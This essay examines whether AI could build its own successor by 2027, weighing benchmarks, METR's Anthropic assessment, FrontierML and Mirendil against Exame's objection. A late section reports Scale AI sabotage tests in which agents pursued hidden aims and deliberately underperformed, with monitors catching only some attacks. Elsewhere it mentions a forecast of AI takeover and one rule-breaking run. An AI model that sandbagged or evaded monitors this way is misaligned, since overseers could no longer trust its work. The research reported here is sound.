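Models did worst at judging quality in the METR update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

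The horizons may be much shorter in practice as well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their own companies. He finds that at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap equals about a year and a half of progress. A constant gap would delay a forecast by that long without disproving the trend, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

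OpenAI published another kind of evidence on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR and found that from February 2026 the loss fell about seven times as fast as in the preceding years. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Clark also named 2027, but people could still be choosing the problems and running the projects when those advances arrive.

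The loss figures don't show that AI caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. gw treats this as the default hypothesis. If it is right, much of the drop in loss came from catching up and will not repeat.

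Loss is also a poor guide to research taste. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier rose about ninefold between the same two models. The likely reason is reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and which the loss does not capture. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) similarly reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

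The most direct evidence on Clark's forecast came from his own company, Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR's central estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

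A doubling in the pace of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in the research itself. Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), reasons that capabilities also depend on the amount of computing, which AI did not increase. Algorithms must therefore have improved two to three times as fast. They depend on experiments as well as researchers' work, so that work must have sped up even more, perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

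This supports a 2027 date better than TasteVal does, since it concerns real frontier research, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed another cause in a November 2026 comment under *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models, nostalgebraist notes, began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and then continued at a steady rate. Anthropic's speed-up could be the same step taken a year later. In that case progress would stay fast but would not keep accelerating.

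### Other forecasters' dates

The METR assessment changed more forecasts than TasteVal did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down a good deal. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They define the milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

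This milestone is the closest to Clark's in these forecasts, and it is probably harder to reach. A company with such a system could develop its next model without human researchers. But an AI might build a slightly better successor while still doing research less well than a team of the best people. It would then meet Clark's description but not that of Lifland and colleagues. If they are right about 2027, Clark very likely is too.

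*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar projection by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does. Todd expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Even then, the last few tasks that need a person could delay a fully autonomous successor for a long time.

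Others named later dates or different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. These forecasters were reacting to METR's report rather than Clark's newsletter, so their agreement with him is somewhat more informative than direct replies would be. But most of them relied on the same largely redacted document, so their views are not independent of one another.

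A broader panel gave much later dates for a broader milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) answered 2047. These dates don't contradict Clark's, because AI could build its successor long before it could do every lawyer's and therapist's job. The panel also answered in April and May, before the summer's mathematical results, TasteVal and the METR assessment. Even so, the twenty-year gap suggests that many panelists expected much slower progress than Clark did.

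### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

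That is far less than six weeks, probably in part because smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues and other companies have not stopped. Even a full six-week delay would be only half a doubling on the TasteVal trend, and would push Clark's milestone into 2028 only if it had been due in the last six weeks of 2027. The 14-day wait could matter more over time, because it applies to every new model and slows the step in which each model helps build the next.

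A much longer pause would not count against the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, which was conditional on no substantial slowdown. Clark attached no such condition to his 2027 prediction, so a long pause could make him wrong about the year even if he had judged the pace of the technology correctly.

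## Exame's objection that planning experiments is not developing a successor

In its report on Clark's forecast, the Brazilian business magazine Exame noted that TasteVal tested whether models can plan and interpret experiments, not whether they can develop their own successors. A model that keeps getting better at planning experiments would still need to be able to do the rest of the work to build its successor.

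Exame is right that planning experiments is not developing a successor, and Jaffe and Sherburn agree, writing that "there remains a large gap between TasteVal and frontier AI R&D". How much this objection counts against Clark's prediction depends on whether you take it as a caution or a refutation.

Exame's objection is a sound caution, because a reader could easily mistake a model that beats experts on TasteVal for one that can build the next model, but it doesn't refute the forecast. Clark wrote only that some system would more likely be able to develop a successor in 2027, not that Opus 5.5 could, and a test of today's models on part of the job can't rule that out. To refute the forecast, a critic would also have to show that some other part of the job will still need people at the end of 2027.

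### The objection as an argument

Spelled out, the objection looks like this:

1. To develop a successor, a system has to do every necessary part of the job, because by definition no person fills in.
2. TasteVal tests only some of those parts, and only on a small scale.
3. A model can be good at those parts without being good at the others.
4. So a high TasteVal score doesn't show that a model can develop a successor, or that it is close to doing so.

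A model can be good at one part of research taste and poor at another, which supports the third premise, even though a more capable model is usually better at many things at once. Opus 5.0 did about as well as the best experts on TasteVal, yet it was close to chance at predicting which research proposals experienced people would prefer.

The first premise implies that the job is much harder than any single test suggests. If the job has six parts, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time with independent failures, it gets through all six only 53% of the time. With twenty such parts, it succeeds only 12% of the time. These figures are too pessimistic for steps that use little of the budget, because a model that notices a mistake can try again. They are more realistic for a training run that uses most of the budget, or for a mistake the model never notices.

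### What developing a successor involves

The table lists the main parts of the job and how far TasteVal tests each one.

| Part of the job | Does TasteVal test it? |
|---|---|
| Choosing research directions | No, the problem is given |
| Gathering data | Partly; in the published example, participants choose from a supplied pool |
| Writing and running large training jobs | No; the jobs are small, and a separate Coder normally writes them |
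| Deciding which results from small experiments will hold in large ones | No, everything has to fit on one chip |
| Evaluating the new model | Partly; participants normally see a score, but four tasks also had a version without one |
| Doing all this without human rescue | Yes, but only within a small project of at most 120 hours |

The last row is a point in TasteVal's favour. Every agent in a model's run is an AI, and people check for cheating only afterwards. When Opus 4.8 also wrote its own code, the submission that counted broke the task rules in 1 of 48 runs, but the model was slightly more likely than in the ordinary set-up to chase random variation in the validation score.

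The third and fourth rows show the biggest gaps, and both come from the small scale of the tasks. A full TasteVal budget of 40 H100 hours costs $100. The startup Mirendil spent up to $10 million, or 100,000 times as much, on computing for its first language model, which was not at the frontier.

For a task to be accepted, a human expert had to be able to get far beyond a naive solution on a single H100 within 40 hours. This rule also excludes problems that appear only when a model is very large or when thousands of chips have to work together. A model could do well on every accepted task without facing the difficulties that take up much of a frontier team's time.

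The tasks also require no real-time coordination with other agents, whereas people on a large project have to divide the work and keep the parts compatible. Jaffe and Sherburn rated their tasks on METR's list of 16 features that make real work messy. The average was 7.5, about twice the figure for METR's original time-horizon tasks. But Jaffe and Sherburn add that the missing features are among the most important for frontier research.

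Working at this scale keeps the test affordable. Testing twenty models six times on each of eight tasks takes nearly a thousand runs, which cost roughly $100,000 in computing at $100 each. At $10 million each, they would cost almost $10 billion. Nobody is going to spend that much to measure research taste, so evidence about the large-scale parts of the job has to come from a few real projects.

### Clark's other evidence

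The best reply to Exame is that Clark based his case on more than TasteVal. His May essay dealt with the engineering, and in October he used TasteVal and the mathematical results only to argue that AI was becoming more creative. Evidence about one part of a job doesn't need to cover the other parts, provided there is evidence about those too.

That reply works only if the other evidence covers the remaining rows of the table. Even then, it has a weakness, because different tests use different models and people supply whatever each test leaves out. Models could pass a separate test of every part without any system having carried its own work from one part to the next. Separate tests could miss a poor choice of data, for example, because it might not become visible until the training run is nearly over.

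In June, Favaro and Clark considered an objection similar to Exame's, that choosing problems, which humans still do, is the work that matters most. They replied with Clark's argument from May that most AI research is methodical work. They also argued that progress would accelerate even if Claude never developed good research taste, because each researcher could direct far more work than before.

The second answer is a good defence of fast progress but doesn't support the forecast of full RSI. They suggest that setting directions might be only a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5%, and AI does the other 95% instantly, the whole process becomes at most 20 times as fast. That would be an enormous change, but people would still have to set directions for every new model. So even evidence of a very large speed-up can't settle whether AI can develop a successor alone.

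### Anthropic's evidence from its own work

To develop a successor, an AI would also have to keep large training systems running and work without humans stepping in when it gets stuck. TasteVal doesn't test either ability, and the June essay, *When AI builds itself*, has the best published evidence on both.

In one case, tens of thousands of training jobs started to crash after a routine upgrade. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster and left it to find the cause. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two or three days. A benchmark on one chip can't include this kind of problem. Still, a person noticed that something was wrong and decided that Claude should look into it, and Anthropic chose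 an example that went well.

The success rates are more informative than a single case. Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted a success only when the task had clearly been done without corrections. So in about a quarter of these sessions, Claude either failed or needed help, and an engineer was there to give it. People would have had to step in often during a project of hundreds of such tasks. That could change quickly at the rate of improvement in the essay, although the last few failures may be much harder to remove than the first.

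Anthropic also tested whether Claude could replace people in checking code. An automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. The engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the result doesn't show that Claude is a worse reviewer than a person. But Favaro and Clark report that human review had become a bottleneck, which means Anthropic was not yet willing to do without it.

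The research project on weak supervisors, in which Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap, covers another part of developing a successor. Several agents worked in parallel and shared their findings, so the project included some of the coordination that TasteVal lacks, but people set the problem and the scoring. The project is also the only item in the essay that directly tests whether a result AI found in small experiments holds in large ones, and the result didn't carry over cleanly. This shows why success in small experiments is not enough, but one result doesn't show that AI is poor at finding ideas that scale, because many of human researchers' ideas also stop working in larger experiments.

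The 52-fold speed-up in training code, which Clark had cited in May, is weaker evidence about large training jobs than it looks. According to a footnote, it should not be read as a real-world training speed-up, because the gain depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Frontier companies have probably already made most of the easy improvements to their own training code.

### FrontierML

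FrontierML comes closer than TasteVal to testing the whole job, though on a similarly small scale. Clark writes in *Import AI 481* that each of its 21 tasks gives the agent a description, a few validation samples, 12 hours on an ordinary computer without an AI chip, and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and computing. The agent must do everything else itself. The final test uses hidden data that differ from the samples, so an agent that fits the samples too closely does badly.

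The tasks leave real choices open. In a task that involved generating screenshots, the best agent adapted an existing image model, while other high-scoring agents had a language model write a program that drew the picture. TasteVal's published example, by contrast, fixes the model's design and the training program.

Opus 5.5 achieved 81% of the human researcher's gain with $10 and 89% with $200. The extra money raised its score by 13.4 points, compared with 10.1 for the researcher and 4.1 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with freely available weights. This suggests that Opus 5.5 can make good use of a bigger budget, which matters for a system that would have to manage a very large one. But the researcher had less room left to improve, so Opus 5.5's larger increase doesn't show that it spends money better.

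FrontierML therefore answers part of Exame's objection. It tests data gathering, training and evaluation together, in a single system working without human help. People still wrote the task descriptions and decided what counted as a good result. The budgets are also tiny, since even if the full $200 went to computing, it would buy only about 80 H100 hours at TasteVal's price.

The agents also relied heavily on models that other people had trained. In 28% of the attempts they added newly trained parts to an existing model or trained a new one from scratch. In the rest they presumably adapted existing models or used them unchanged. That is sensible on a $200 budget, but it skips the stage that makes a frontier model so expensive. An agent that adapts a model well may not know how to train a better one from raw text.

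### Mirendil

Mirendil's project, in which one researcher trained a language model from scratch with AI's help, covers the stage that FrontierML mostly skips. The training data were all public, and the code was new apart from standard software libraries. Clark thinks that a year earlier such a project would have required a team of ten or more people. The budget of under $10 million covered both the small experiments and the final run.

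The resulting model, Mirendil-Base, has between 100 and 500 billion parameters, at least 3,000 times as many as the small model in TasteVal's published example. It does better than several well-known open models at the same stage of training, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, but worse than Kimi K3. Mirendil is also training two larger versions. When Clark wrote about them in *Import AI 478*, one was about 80% through training and the other about 19%, and both already beat Kimi K3.

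The strongest evidence here on the move from small experiments to large ones comes from Mirendil. It reports that the improvement from its first model to the next larger one has so far followed its scaling trends, which predict a large model's performance from that of smaller ones. The methods seem to have kept working as the models grew.

We can't tell from the project who was responsible for that. In his summary of the announcement, Clark doesn't say how often the researcher overruled the AI, rejected a bad idea or rescued a failing run. A fully autonomous version may be close if the researcher mostly approved sensible plans, but it may be far away if a handful of human decisions saved the project, even though those decisions took very little time. The reduction from ten people to one doesn't show which of these happened.

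Mirendil-Base is not clearly a successor in the strict sense either. A successor has to be better than the model that built it, and Mirendil compared Mirendil-Base with open models, not with the AI systems that helped make it. Mirendil expects its next model to be built only "partly by Mirendil models". A strong AI that helps a person train a weaker one has shown much of the skill needed to build a successor, but it hasn't yet built a model better than itself.

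### Judging the result

A system that develops its successor also has to judge whether the new model is any good. In June, Favaro and Clark listed knowing which results to trust among the things people still did better than Claude. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly found in TasteVal that the models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything.

This weakness would be serious in a system that works alone. If a model mistakes a lucky score for a real improvement, it may accept a successor that is no better than itself, then use it to build the next one. Hard tests with fixed answers would catch some of these errors, but somebody has to choose the tests, and a successor can score higher on them while getting worse at something they leave out.

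A benchmark from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives more encouraging evidence on whether models can distinguish reliable information from unreliable. Clark explains in *Import AI 482* that an agent must work out a material's thermal properties using a simulator that may be wrong in undisclosed ways. The agent can design four further heating experiments, and must then report a range for each property that reflects its uncertainty. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 were reliable at their ordinary settings. They measured where the simulator was and wasn't accurate.

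The problem is similar to deciding what you can infer about a large training run from a small one, which is also a cheap and imperfect stand-in. In TasteVal, Fable 5.1 rarely checked whether a gain was luck, so the newer model's caution may be a real improvement. But the agents could test the simulator against real measurements of the same sample, whereas the equivalent check for a large training run might cost millions of dollars.

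Companies will also need to know whether the system doing the judging is honest. Scale AI's sabotage tests, described in *Import AI 481*, used 14 tasks from the training of a successor, such as filtering data and building the model that scores answers. When set to flag only 2% of innocent runs, the AI monitors caught between 56% and 81% of the attacks that achieved their hidden aim. They did worst when an agent deliberately underperformed, with each monitor catching one of nine successful attempts. These results are a reason to expect that people will keep checking the work even after the system no longer needs their help, but they don't count against Clark's forecast, which is about what a system can do.

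### A result that would answer the objection

Separate pieces of existing evidence cover most of the table, but in every large project a person still does some essential part of the work. A complete project in which no person did any essential part would directly answer Exame's objection. Clark described nearly this test to Axios in May, when he imagined telling a system to make a better version of itself and leaving it to do so.

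To make the result convincing, a company would give a model a budget and that single instruction. The model would choose the research directions, gather the data, run the small experiments, decide which findings to expect to hold at full scale and carry out the final training run. People could stop the project for safety, but any technical help would count as a failure. Outside evaluators would compare the new model with the model that built it on tests neither had seen, including some without an automatic score. They would also need the full record of the project, because a single well-timed human hint could determine whether it succeeded.

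A company could start with a cheaper version by repeating Mirendil's project without the researcher. Each run would cost under $10 million, so several companies could afford more than one. Success would show that one system can do the whole job at that size, as in the proof of concept Clark predicted in May for models below the frontier. If the model running the project was much stronger than the one it produced, this would not yet be full RSI, which requires the new model to outperform the one that built it. The most demanding version of the test would then give the new model the same instruction.
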